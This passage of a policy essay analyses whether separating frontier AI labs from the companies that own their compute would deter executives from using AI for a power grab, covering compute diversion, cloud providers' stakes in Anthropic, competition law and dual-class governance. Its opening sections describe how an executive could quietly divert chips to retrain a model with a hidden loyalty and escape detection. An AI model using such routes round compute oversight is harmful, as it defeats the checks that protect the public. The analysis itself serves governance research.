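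Epoch AI estimates that a million H100e could simultaneously handle dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. The diverted chips could therefore handle a few. That is too little to train a new frontier model from scratch in 2026, but probably plenty to retrain an existing one. Adding a hidden loyalty to one might take far less than 5% of DeepMind's compute, in which case nobody would discover it by counting operations.

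### Who would notice

If a lab of the same size rented its chips and the executive wanted the 79,150 H100e on top of what it already had, someone would have to ask the provider for them. They would cost about $76 million for the month at $1.34 per H100e-hour, the rate used earlier to estimate the size of Meta's rentals. The provider would also have to find them in a very tight market. Pichai said in October that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. Several people at the provider would therefore know about the request, and the lab's executive couldn't order them to keep quiet.

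The executive could avoid all this by taking the chips from the lab's existing allocation. Large customers usually reserve capacity and pay for it whether they use it or not, so the bill would stay the same and the account manager would have no reason to call. Site operators might notice that chips once busiest in the daytime were now running at full load around the clock. But labs routinely move chips between inference and training, and a provider wouldn't ordinarily ask why.

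The table below compares the people who might notice in each case.

| Who | What they might notice | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| *Rented chips* | | |
| Provider's account manager | A request for more chips | Provider's management |
| Provider's capacity planners | The same request, and whether they can meet it | Provider's management |
| Provider's site operators | A change from inference to training | Provider's management |
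| Lab's finance staff | A larger bill, if the chips are extra | Lab's chief executive |
| *One firm* | | |
| Capacity planners | Chips missing from the plan | Head of infrastructure, then the firm's chief executive |
| Finance staff | Very little, since the firm already owns the chips | Finance chief, then the firm's chief executive |
| Site operators | A large, steady job with an unfamiliar name | Head of infrastructure, then the firm's chief executive |
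| Cloud, Search and other teams | Fewer chips than they expected | Their own heads, then the firm's chief executive |

In an integrated firm, how well a compute check works depends a lot on which executive is responsible. The head of DeepMind would have trouble hiding such a project from Pichai, who can see usage by team, or from the infrastructure staff, who work for Vahdat. Google can therefore still check the head of its lab through compute, and may be better informed than any cloud company would be. But this doesn't restrain the chief executive, because everyone in the lower half of the table ultimately answers to him.

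Rival teams are the most likely to complain, because they lose compute. But 79,150 H100e is only about 2% of the chips in operation at Google, and teams there are used to losing compute to higher-priority projects. One engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google usually responds to something badly underperforming with a huge reorganisation and a reallocation of compute. Anyone who complained might be told that the chips were needed for an important training run. That was true in 2024, and a team in Search or Cloud would have no easy way to find out whether it was true this time.

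The chief executive of an integrated firm can also draw on chips from outside the lab. Epoch AI has published two estimates of Google's running chips at the end of 2025, 3.4 million and around 4 million H100 equivalents, which leaves roughly 1.8 to 2.4 million that DeepMind wasn't using. Cloud customers had contracts for many of these, but Pichai could have reassigned others without asking anyone outside the company.

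### Was the check ever strong?

A fair objection is that integration removes very little, because cloud companies rarely look at what labs are doing and make more money as the labs grow. They keep records for billing and maintenance, and their contracts and privacy policies discourage them from looking further. Heim and colleagues worry about close partnerships between separate companies, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, almost as much as about single firms. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in both cases, because provider and lab both gain from rapid progress. Pichai's promise to honour every commitment reassures a lab that needs chips, but it also suggests that Google would be very reluctant to cut off a customer because of a suspicion.

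The objection is mostly right about everyday detection. If a renting lab's chief executive diverted 5% of its existing chips for a month, the provider probably wouldn't notice, and probably wouldn't act if it did. But the provider would still have records. If an employee of the lab later went to a journalist or regulator, those records could show when the work took place and how much compute it used, even if the chief executive had deleted everything on the lab's side. An employee of an integrated firm might have no such evidence.

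When chips are scarce, a provider also loses less revenue by dropping a customer, because others are waiting for the capacity. SpaceX implied this when it told the US securities regulator how easily it could find another use for Anthropic's capacity. A provider that learned of an attempted power grab on its machines would also have to consider its own legal position and reputation. A provider might therefore act, but there is no public record of a cloud company cutting off a frontier lab because of what the lab's leaders were doing.

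The check is likely to matter most for a project that keeps growing. Running millions of copies of a model for months, on top of the lab's normal work, would take more chips than most labs have to spare. The chief executive of a lab that rents its chips would have to ask another company for more, perhaps more than once, and give some explanation each time. The chief executive of Google or Meta could take them from another division.

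## Does a separate compute owner reduce the danger or move it to a few cloud companies?

If a lab rents its chips, its chief executive would have to win over or deceive the cloud company's leaders to use them for a power grab. But those leaders are also in a position to attempt one, because they control a great deal of compute and the labs' models are stored on their machines. Separate ownership makes a power grab less likely only if cloud companies would prevent more abuse by lab leaders than they would commit themselves.

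### Why two companies might be safer than one

Suppose a lab's chief executive wants millions of copies of an unreleased model to spend months breaking into military networks. If the lab rents its chips, the executive needs either an accomplice in the chip owner's senior leadership or a cover story that the owner will accept for months.

A lab's chief executive would find it hard to recruit an accomplice at the cloud company. Its leaders would risk prison in return for a promise that the chief executive could break once the AI had made partners unnecessary. Asking is also dangerous, because the person asked can go to the police. A cloud executive who wanted a lab's help would face the same difficulty.

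Forethought recommends "vertical disintegration", which means putting successive stages of production under different owners. It argues that it is much harder for one person or small group to gain an overwhelming advantage when several organisations share the decisions. It would encourage separate firms that fine-tune models (train a finished model further), build software around them or sell access to them, and it would discourage AI companies from designing their own chips. Its examples don't include separating data centres from labs, but the same reasoning applies, arguably with more force, because a compute owner can turn off its chips, while a chip designer has little say over chips it has sold.

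Cloud companies do sometimes act against powerful customers. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the report. In September it disabled some of the unit's services. A compute owner would have to check on a lab in roughly the same way. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it where to look, which is a reason for caution about relying on such checks.

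### Why the danger might only move

Very few companies could supply a frontier lab's compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts compute contracts at face value, including upper limits that buyers may never reach. OpenAI accounts for $730 billion of the total and Anthropic for $672 billion. Among the sellers, Oracle and Microsoft have about $300 billion each and Amazon has $248 billion, so three companies have more than half of the business. An executive at one of them could be in a position to interfere with two frontier labs at once, while the head of an integrated developer starts with only one lab's models.

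A cloud company's leaders could coerce a tenant by threatening to withdraw its compute unless it gave them, for example, a version of its best model without guardrails. A provider can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before cutting it off for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. A frontier lab would need far longer to replace a lost data center campus than Parler, a small company with modest computing needs, took to recover. But the lab would also have better lawyers and probably a contract that made it harder to cut off.

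A cloud provider could also copy a tenant's weights, since a model has to be in a chip's memory to run and the provider has physical control of the chip. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), reasoning that a lab's weights can't be safer than the companies that host them. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could protect its weights from a determined espionage team inside one of its cloud providers. This is an inference from how data centres work, and there is no public evidence that any provider has stolen a lab's weights. But a provider that did would have both the model and the chips an insider needs.

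Microsoft would not have to steal OpenAI's models to use them in a coup. Under the companies' October 2025 agreement, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and had rights to use its models and products until 2032. A licence to sell a model does not permit its use in a coup, but it means Microsoft would already have access to the model.

### Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic

A compute owner that has invested heavily in a lab renting its compute may not want to find anything wrong there. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 required it to publish far more about investments by compute owners than OpenAI has. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

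Under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), citing the prospectus, reports that Google also promised up to $20 billion in further financing until December 2030. That commitment falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside Anthropic's listing, and Google agreed to buy about $10 billion. Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same preferred shares under an April agreement and promised up to $15 billion more.

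The ownership projections in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The amended spending minimums come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and the end dates come from Zinner.

| Cloud company | Projected share of Anthropic after the listing | Least Anthropic must spend with it | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
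| Google | 13.7% | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | 14.7% | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Owns shares, but no projection | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

(Amazon's projected share is above the 12% cap in its agreements, but Amazon can waive the cap.)

Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June, according to Fortune (2026). At that valuation, a 13.7% share would be worth about $132 billion, more than Google is sure to receive from the cloud contract over the next seven years. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026 alone. So if either company cut Anthropic off and the news made Anthropic's share price collapse, that company might lose more on its shares than in cloud revenue. A large shareholder does have a reason to watch for scandals that could ruin the company, but it has an equally good reason to deal with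 them quietly.

These shares don't let Google or Amazon choose Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that generally has no votes. A company belonging to the co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. The cloud companies' influence comes from their financing terms. Google can postpone some of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon provides its financing in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets and milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

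The same companies also help Anthropic find customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

Anthropic would have trouble leaving. It owes the minimums in the table whether or not it uses the chips, and it can end the agreements only if a supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem. (It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver.) This weakens Anthropic's position if a supplier applies pressure without breaching the contract, such as by slowing delivery or offering worse prices for anything beyond the contract. If a supplier cut Anthropic off without a contractual reason, that would presumably count as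 a breach and release Anthropic from the payments, but Anthropic would still have to find chips elsewhere.

Anthropic's dependence on Google goes beyond Google's own data centres. Parekh counts roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments as tied to Google's TPUs. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic put its total commitments and leases at about $895 billion in November. Google's chips are therefore involved in nearly half of the total. These commitments include a planned purchase of $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for delivery from 2028 to 2031. Broadcom also leases chips to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes, which makes it a lender to Anthropic as well.

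Even when a lab files publicly, outsiders usually learn about these ties from only one of the parties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed that year. Both parties named only four of the 18 relationships, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. The four do not include Google's shareholding or its cloud contract, which the comparison counts separately.

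### OpenAI and Google

Google's relationship with OpenAI is newer and much less well documented. OpenAI has rented from Google Cloud since 2025, and in October 2026 it said it would offer its models there too, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI собралась закупать ИИ-чипы Google, чтобы меньше зависеть от Nvidia* (2026). The same month, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, citing a single unnamed source. The price and quantity are unknown. According to LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026), OpenAI half-confirmed that it would put TPUs in data centres dedicated to its own AI.

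A chip supplier's ability to check a lab depends on whether it rents out the chips or sells them. If OpenAI rents TPUs in a Google data centre, Google can see how much electricity they use and turn them off. If OpenAI buys TPUs and puts them in a building it controls, Google can do neither. If they go into a building run by Oracle, which has also begun offering TPUs, Oracle can do both. A report that Google is "supplying" a lab therefore doesn't show whether Google can monitor the lab's chips or turn them off.

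### A model with four chances

A simple model helps show what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that a lab's leaders attempt abuse over some period. If they also own the chips, no outside compute owner can stop them, so the danger is *p*.

With a separate compute owner, the attempt gets through only if the owner misses it or joins in. Call the chance of that *m*. But the owner's leaders might attempt abuse themselves, with chance *r*, and *q* is the chance that they could then do it alone with the tenant's models. The danger is now roughly

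*pm* + *rq*

Separation helps if this is smaller than *p*, which is the same as saying

*p*(1 − *m*) > *rq*

The left side is the abuse that the compute owner stops, and the right side is the abuse that it adds.

Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers below are illustrative. Both examples assume that the two sets of leaders have the same 2% chance of attempting abuse (*p* = *r* = 2%).

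| | Illustration 1: watchful owner | Illustration 2: compliant owner |
|---|---|---|
| Owner misses the abuse or joins in (*m*) | 30% | 90% |
| Owner could act alone with the tenant's models (*q*) | 10% | 50% |
| Danger from the lab's leaders (*pm*) | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Danger from the owner's leaders (*rq*) | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Total with two firms | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Danger with one firm (*p*) | 2% | 2% |

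Separation cuts the danger by more than half in the first illustration and increases it in the second. When *p* and *r* are equal, they cancel out, and separation helps whenever *m* + *q* is below 100%. So whether separation helps depends on how often the compute owner would fail to stop the lab and how much it could do without the lab's help, rather than on whether tech executives in general are trustworthy.

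As a rough guess, *m* might well be 90% or higher for a small, quiet diversion of the lab's existing chips, and *q* would then have to be below 10% for separation to help. For a project that keeps needing more chips, *m* should be much lower.

Companies that would do well on one measure tend to do badly on the other. Oracle has no notable lab and would probably struggle more than Google to misuse a stolen model, which suggests a low *q*. But all of the roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire counts for Oracle comes from OpenAI, and a company so dependent on one customer will be very reluctant to accuse it of anything. Google could more easily survive losing Anthropic or OpenAI, but it also has the staff, chips and ambition to use their models.

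### What the model leaves out

How much danger a tenant's models add depends partly on how good the cloud company's own models are. Google's leaders could misuse Gemini whether or not Anthropic rents from Google, so *rq* should include only the additional danger from having Anthropic's models within reach. If Gemini is about as good, that addition may be small. The objection that renting gives power to cloud companies is stronger for Amazon and Microsoft. Both have huge numbers of chips, but their labs appear to be well behind the frontier, so a tenant's model could give their leaders capabilities they lack.

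The model also has only one compute owner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each have several. If the lab in the first illustration used four cloud companies, each adding 0.2%, and *m* stayed at 30%, the total would rise from 0.8% to 1.4%, which is still below 2%. But each owner would see only part of the lab's work, so *m* could rise unless the owners shared what they saw. Having several suppliers also makes a lab harder to coerce, because it can turn to the others.

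Motives can be correlated too. A war or national emergency might persuade the leaders of both companies that they ought to take control, or both might be seeking favour with the same politician. An average *m* of 30% would then be misleading, because the lab's leaders would be most likely to act when the compute owner was least likely to stop them. The shareholdings described above create a milder version of this problem, since both companies gain when the lab's value rises.

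The model leaves out deterrence, which would favour separation. It keeps *p* at 2% in all cases, although a chief executive who expects to need another company's cooperation may never start. If that halved *p* in the second illustration, the total would be 0.9% + 1.0% = 1.9%, slightly less than for one firm. Such deterrence is plausible, but it depends on executives believing that the other company might refuse, and they probably know well how rarely cloud companies ask questions.

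Separating the lab from the compute owner probably reduces the danger from large, long-running projects but does little about small ones. The benefit shrinks as cloud companies acquire bigger stakes in the labs that rent from them, or rights to use those labs' models. This gives limited support to a policy of keeping labs and compute owners separate.

### Could competition law separate compute from labs?

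Economists' worries about vertical integration in AI have been about competition rather than coups. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, studies the market for large AI models, which has large economies of scale, and examines the risks that the market may tip towards a dominant firm and that firms may integrate vertically. In general, a company that owns both a scarce input and a business that uses it can favour its own business by refusing to supply rivals or charging them more. Integration can also lower costs, so economists don't usually regard it as harmful in itself. Korinek and Vipra also warn that concentration in a market for much more advanced AI could give a few organisations unprecedented power.

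In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or rights to some revenue, along with various rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff worried that these terms could make it harder for labs to switch providers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or propose a break-up.

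A compute partner with access to a lab's technical information is more likely to notice something strange, which lowers *m*, but it can also use the lab's models without the lab more easily, which raises *q*. The FTC staff treated such access as a competition problem, but a regulator that limited it could make abuse by a lab's leaders slightly harder to detect.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 not to open a full merger investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of its commercial policy, partly because OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute. In July 2025, a separate inquiry into cloud services found that competition wasn't working well and recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it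 impose special rules on them. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether to designate the two companies' cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. Both cloud investigations were mainly concerned with customers' difficulty in switching or combining clouds.

None of this would put data centres and labs under different owners. The EU's act does allow the Commission to order structural changes, but only after a gatekeeper has systematically broken the rules, which in practice means at least three findings against it in eight years.

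No authority has come closer to separating a cloud company from a frontier lab than the US Justice Department did in its search monopoly case against Google. In November 2024 the department asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. The judge declined in September 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and in November a different judge rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp.

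Those cases were about monopolies in search and social media, and a case for splitting Google's data centres from DeepMind would be weaker still. A court would want proof that Google had harmed competition. It isn't an offence for a company to build data centres and use them for its own lab, and competition law doesn't count the possibility that a chief executive will misuse them as a harm. Blocking mergers wouldn't have helped much either. xAI owned most of its compute before SpaceX bought the company, so blocking that purchase would have left the lab and its chips together.

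A legislature could ban the combination, as Congress has done in other industries. A 1906 law stopped US railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they couldn't squeeze out rival producers who depended on the same tracks. A similar law for AI would have to cover who controls the companies as well as their corporate form. In an ordinary spin-off, existing shareholders receive shares in the new company, so a founder with most of the votes in the old firm could end up with most of the votes in both.

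### The break-up of the Bell System

The closest precedent for this kind of forced separation is probably the breakup of AT&T. Its Bell System ran most of America's local telephone networks, carried long-distance calls and made telephone equipment. Rivals in long distance and equipment needed access to the local networks, and the government accused AT&T of abusing its control of those networks. Under a settlement, AT&T gave up the local networks to seven regional companies on 1 January 1984. It kept long distance, manufacturing and most of its research laboratory, Bell Labs.

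*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patenting by US inventors rose by 19% after the breakup. Companies outside the Bell System were responsible for the increase, while Bell's patenting fell. This is decent evidence that separating a bottleneck from the businesses that depend on it can encourage newcomers, at least where the owner had been keeping them out.

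It offers little evidence about abuse of power by executives, which nobody was trying to measure. Patents are also an awkward measure of success here, because faster progress in AI could bring the danger sooner. The separation also did not last. In 2005 SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought what remained of AT&T and took its name, and by the end of 2006 the new AT&T owned four of the original seven. A law separating compute owners from labs would need to prevent similar mergers over time.

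### What a split would cost

The Bell break-up took just over nine years, from the government's lawsuit against AT&T in November 1974 to January 1984. Nine years ago, OpenAI had not released its first GPT model. Even if Congress acted much faster than a court, Google would need time to divide staff, chips, software and contracts that it has never had to separate. A power grab that depends on very advanced AI could well become possible before the split was complete.

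Separation also raises some costs. Google designs its chips and models together, which would be harder for two firms to do under a contract. A separate compute owner would also want a profit on every chip-hour. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue, or about $9 billion, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner. If independent providers charged 10% more, it would have spent about another $900 million in those six months. In petrol retailing, a much simpler industry, the FTC economist Michael Vita estimated in 2000 that state laws against refiners running their own stations had raised prices by two to three cents a gallon. The effect in AI could be larger or smaller, and labs have shown that they will pay a great deal for compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of it on short contracts, at significantly higher prices than it pays under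 long ones.

A split would give a second company's staff physical access to machines that hold the weights. It would hinder a dishonest chief executive but help a foreign spy, who could choose which of the two companies to infiltrate. Better hardware encryption might eventually remove much of this disadvantage by letting a provider run a model that it cannot read. Encryption would also lower *q*. It is one of the few measures that would protect a lab from its cloud provider while leaving the provider able to shut off the machines.

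Opponents would also argue that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which could go on combining labs and data centres while their American competitors reorganised. This objection is serious if a split would set American companies back by years, but less so if it would just make compute somewhat more expensive, since Chinese companies owned only about a twentieth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

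These drawbacks mean that forcing Google, Meta or SpaceX to break up is probably not worthwhile in the next few years. The benefit is uncertain even in theory, and could be cancelled out if the new compute owner held a large stake in the lab that rents from it. Preserving the separation that already exists would have much smaller drawbacks. Competition authorities could block a cloud company from buying a frontier lab that it supplies, and could scrutinise more closely any agreement that gives the cloud company a large stake in the lab or a licence to its models. This would help keep OpenAI and Anthropic independent of their cloud providers, but it would not change today's integrated developers.

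## Who inside Google, Meta and SpaceX can overrule their leaders?

When an AI developer owns its computers, its directors and shareholders are the obvious people to overrule the chief executive. Shareholders elect the board, which can normally dismiss the chief executive, ask how the chips are being used and stop a project. This check is weaker at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, because one or two founders at each have enough votes to replace the board.

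### Ten votes per share

The founders' control comes from *dual-class shares*, a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder keeps 10 Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public buys 90 Class A shares with one vote each:

Founder: 10 × 10 = 100 votes

Public: 90 × 1 = 90 votes

The founder has 53% of the votes with 10% of the shares. If one holder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, that holder needs only about 9.1% of the shares for a majority.

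All three companies give each Class B share ten votes. The table uses Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) and a summary of SpaceX's May 2026 filing by investingLive (2026). The last column is calculated from the numbers in those documents.

| Company | Founder | Share of votes | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page | 27.4% | 5.8% |
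| Alphabet | Sergey Brin | 25.3% | 5.4% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 85.1% | About half |

The Alphabet percentages exclude its Class C shares, which have no votes. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so it can hand out stock without weakening the founders' control. Musk's share of SpaceX's stock is uncertain. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in May, shareholders said he held 42% of the stock and 79% of the votes.

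Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have a majority of the votes only when they vote together, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide between them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1% of the votes, and the founders could have him removed. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also has voting control.

But Brin also works at Google. He came out of retirement to work on Gemini, and in April 2026 he urged hundreds of employees at a town hall to move faster, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report. When asked about his role in June, Brin said he would "poke and prod" Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, and his team. Because Brin could help to dismiss Pichai, Pichai would be in an awkward position if Brin wanted chips for an unexplained project.

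Founders usually defend this arrangement by saying it lets them ignore short-term pressure from investors, but it also lets them ignore investors' serious concerns. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, points out that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used similar power to fund bets that took a decade to succeed, while at many other companies it protected failing management. Google's long investment in DeepMind is arguably one of the successes.

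Most of Meta's other shareholders seem to want the structure gone. A proposal to end it at Meta's May 2026 meeting got 26.5% of the vote, according to the newsletter post *Meta AGM Results*. Meta reported the number of shares represented at the meeting, which carried about 5.18 billion votes in all. Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion of them. If he voted against the proposal, the calculation for everyone else is:

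26.5% × 5.18 billion = 1.37 billion votes in favour

1.37 billion ÷ (5.18 billion − 3.42 billion) = 78%

The true figure is probably a little higher, since some of the shares represented may not have been voted on this item. So at least three-quarters of the other votes went against Zuckerberg, and the proposal still failed. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* describes a shareholder proposal to move Alphabet to one vote per share over about seven years. That proposal can't pass either unless Page or Brin supports it.

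### What directors can do

Alphabet's board has many of the features that governance experts recommend. Seven of its ten nominees in 2026 were independent, the chair is not an executive, and the independent directors meet without management every quarter. The audit committee's duties include overseeing risks to the capacity of Google's infrastructure. In October 2025 the board created a committee for legal and operational risks.

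None of this lets the directors see what individual chips are doing. They depend on management for information, and an executive could start and finish the 30-day diversion described earlier between two quarterly meetings.

The rules on conflicts of interest have a similar gap. Alphabet's audit committee must review deals between the company and its directors, executives or large shareholders. For example, Alphabet charged LTA Research, an airship company affiliated with Brin, about $8.4 million for hangar space between January 2025 and March 2026, and the committee compared the price with market rates. The committee would presumably also have to review a deal to rent chips to Brin's company, but it would have no deal to review if he wanted the same chips for a project within Google.

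At Meta, 11 of the 12 directors nominated in 2026 were independent, but Zuckerberg chairs the board. If the other directors dismissed him as chief executive, he could use his votes to elect new directors who would reappoint him. Directors can also go on to work for the chief executive they were meant to supervise. Dina Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and now helps lead Meta Compute, the company's data centre group.

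SpaceX's directors have even less power over Musk. He is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the nine-member board, according to *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* (Wang, 2026). Only Class B shareholders can remove him from the board or as chairman or chief executive, and he holds nearly all the Class B shares. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called this "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

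Musk also chooses the board. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, he elects a majority of the directors through his Class B shares and the rest through his majority of all votes. That makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from having a mostly independent board but still require an independent audit committee.

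Directors whom a founder can replace still have some power, especially when a decision has to go through formal steps. When Musk said in October 2026 that merging SpaceX with Tesla, his car company, would be a good idea, both boards set up special committees, as Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports. A merger needs documents, valuations and approvals, and directors can slow it down by withholding their approval, but reassigning chips requires none of these.

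Directors can also resign. A US-listed company must announce the departure within four business days and describe any disagreement about how the company was run that led to it. Several resignations at once would be a very public warning, but only about something the directors had already discovered.

A board may have less power in practice than its legal rights suggest. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, and he couldn't vote them out, but he still got his job back because investors and staff wanted him to return. Directors at Meta or SpaceX would face the same pressure with a weaker legal position.

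### Shareholders in court

Shareholders who lose every vote can still sue. Directors and controlling shareholders have legal duties to the company, and a judge can make them testify and hand over emails.

Such suits have occasionally stopped a founder from gaining more control. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could sell most of his stock without losing control. Shareholders sued in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla in a case brought by a shareholder who owned nine shares, but the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025.

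SpaceX has tried to prevent suits like these. It is incorporated in Texas, and its rules forbid class actions and send shareholder disputes to arbitration or the state's new Business Court. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* calls this framework untested, and lawyers expect challenges to it. It could backfire by producing an impractical number of separate arbitrations. But the law professor Ann Lipton thinks there won't be a lawsuit in most cases, as she told TechCrunch in *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*. Arbitration is also usually private, so evidence that would have come out in court might stay hidden.

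Lawsuits are too slow to be much use against a power grab in progress. The Tesla case took more than seven years. Lawsuits could still deter executives and directors who expect the company to go on existing under the same laws. That expectation is reasonable in a dispute about pay, but not for someone planning a coup.

### What DeepMind asked for

Boards and courts act on a company from the top, but DeepMind's leaders tried for years, from inside Google, to keep their lab independent. Their attempt is the longest test of whether a lab can do this when its parent company owns its computers.

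DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the lab to Google in January 2014. Facebook also wanted to buy it, so the founders could ask for more than money. Time later reported that Google agreed to set up an ethics board and promised that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. According to a 2019 article in 1843, the Economist's magazine, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement also gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at nearly every intellectual task) that DeepMind built.

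On paper, this was a stronger check than any a cloud company has over a tenant today. But the board needed members who would meet, ask questions and disagree with Google, and Google never said who they were. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes what seems to have been the board's only meeting with outsiders, held at SpaceX and attended by Musk, Page and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Musk was unimpressed and co-founded OpenAI soon afterwards.

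DeepMind's leaders then tried to make the lab a more separate company, after Google's 2015 reorganisation under a new parent company, Alphabet, gave them a chance to do so. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for this. One idea was to give DeepMind the kind of legal structure that non-profits use, because its leaders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. At a 2017 staff retreat in Scotland, they said DeepMind would become a "global interest company". In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work.

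Alphabet's management could refuse to make DeepMind independent because Alphabet owned the lab and paid its bills. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year. The lab reported its first profit in 2020, but its revenue came from doing research for other Alphabet companies. An independent DeepMind would have had to give up its only important customer or persuade Alphabet to keep paying for a lab it no longer controlled.

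The founders could have threatened to leave, but they would have lost the lab's code, models and chips. Investors have since become much more willing to fund researchers who leave. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, left in 2026 and raised $1.1 billion for a new company, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). According to the same report, Google plans to spend up to $205 billion on data centres and other capital projects this year, almost 200 times what Silver raised. A researcher who leaves can now start a respectable lab, but it won't have anything close to Google's compute.

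The commercial pressure increased after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and Google declared a "code red". In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab. He said a single team using Google's computing power would make faster progress. Hassabis gained researchers and influence within Google as head of the combined lab. But DeepMind now had to build Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products, and its priorities became much harder to separate from the rest of the company's.

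### The weapons pledge

Google's staff once showed that they could change company policy. In 2018 more than 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

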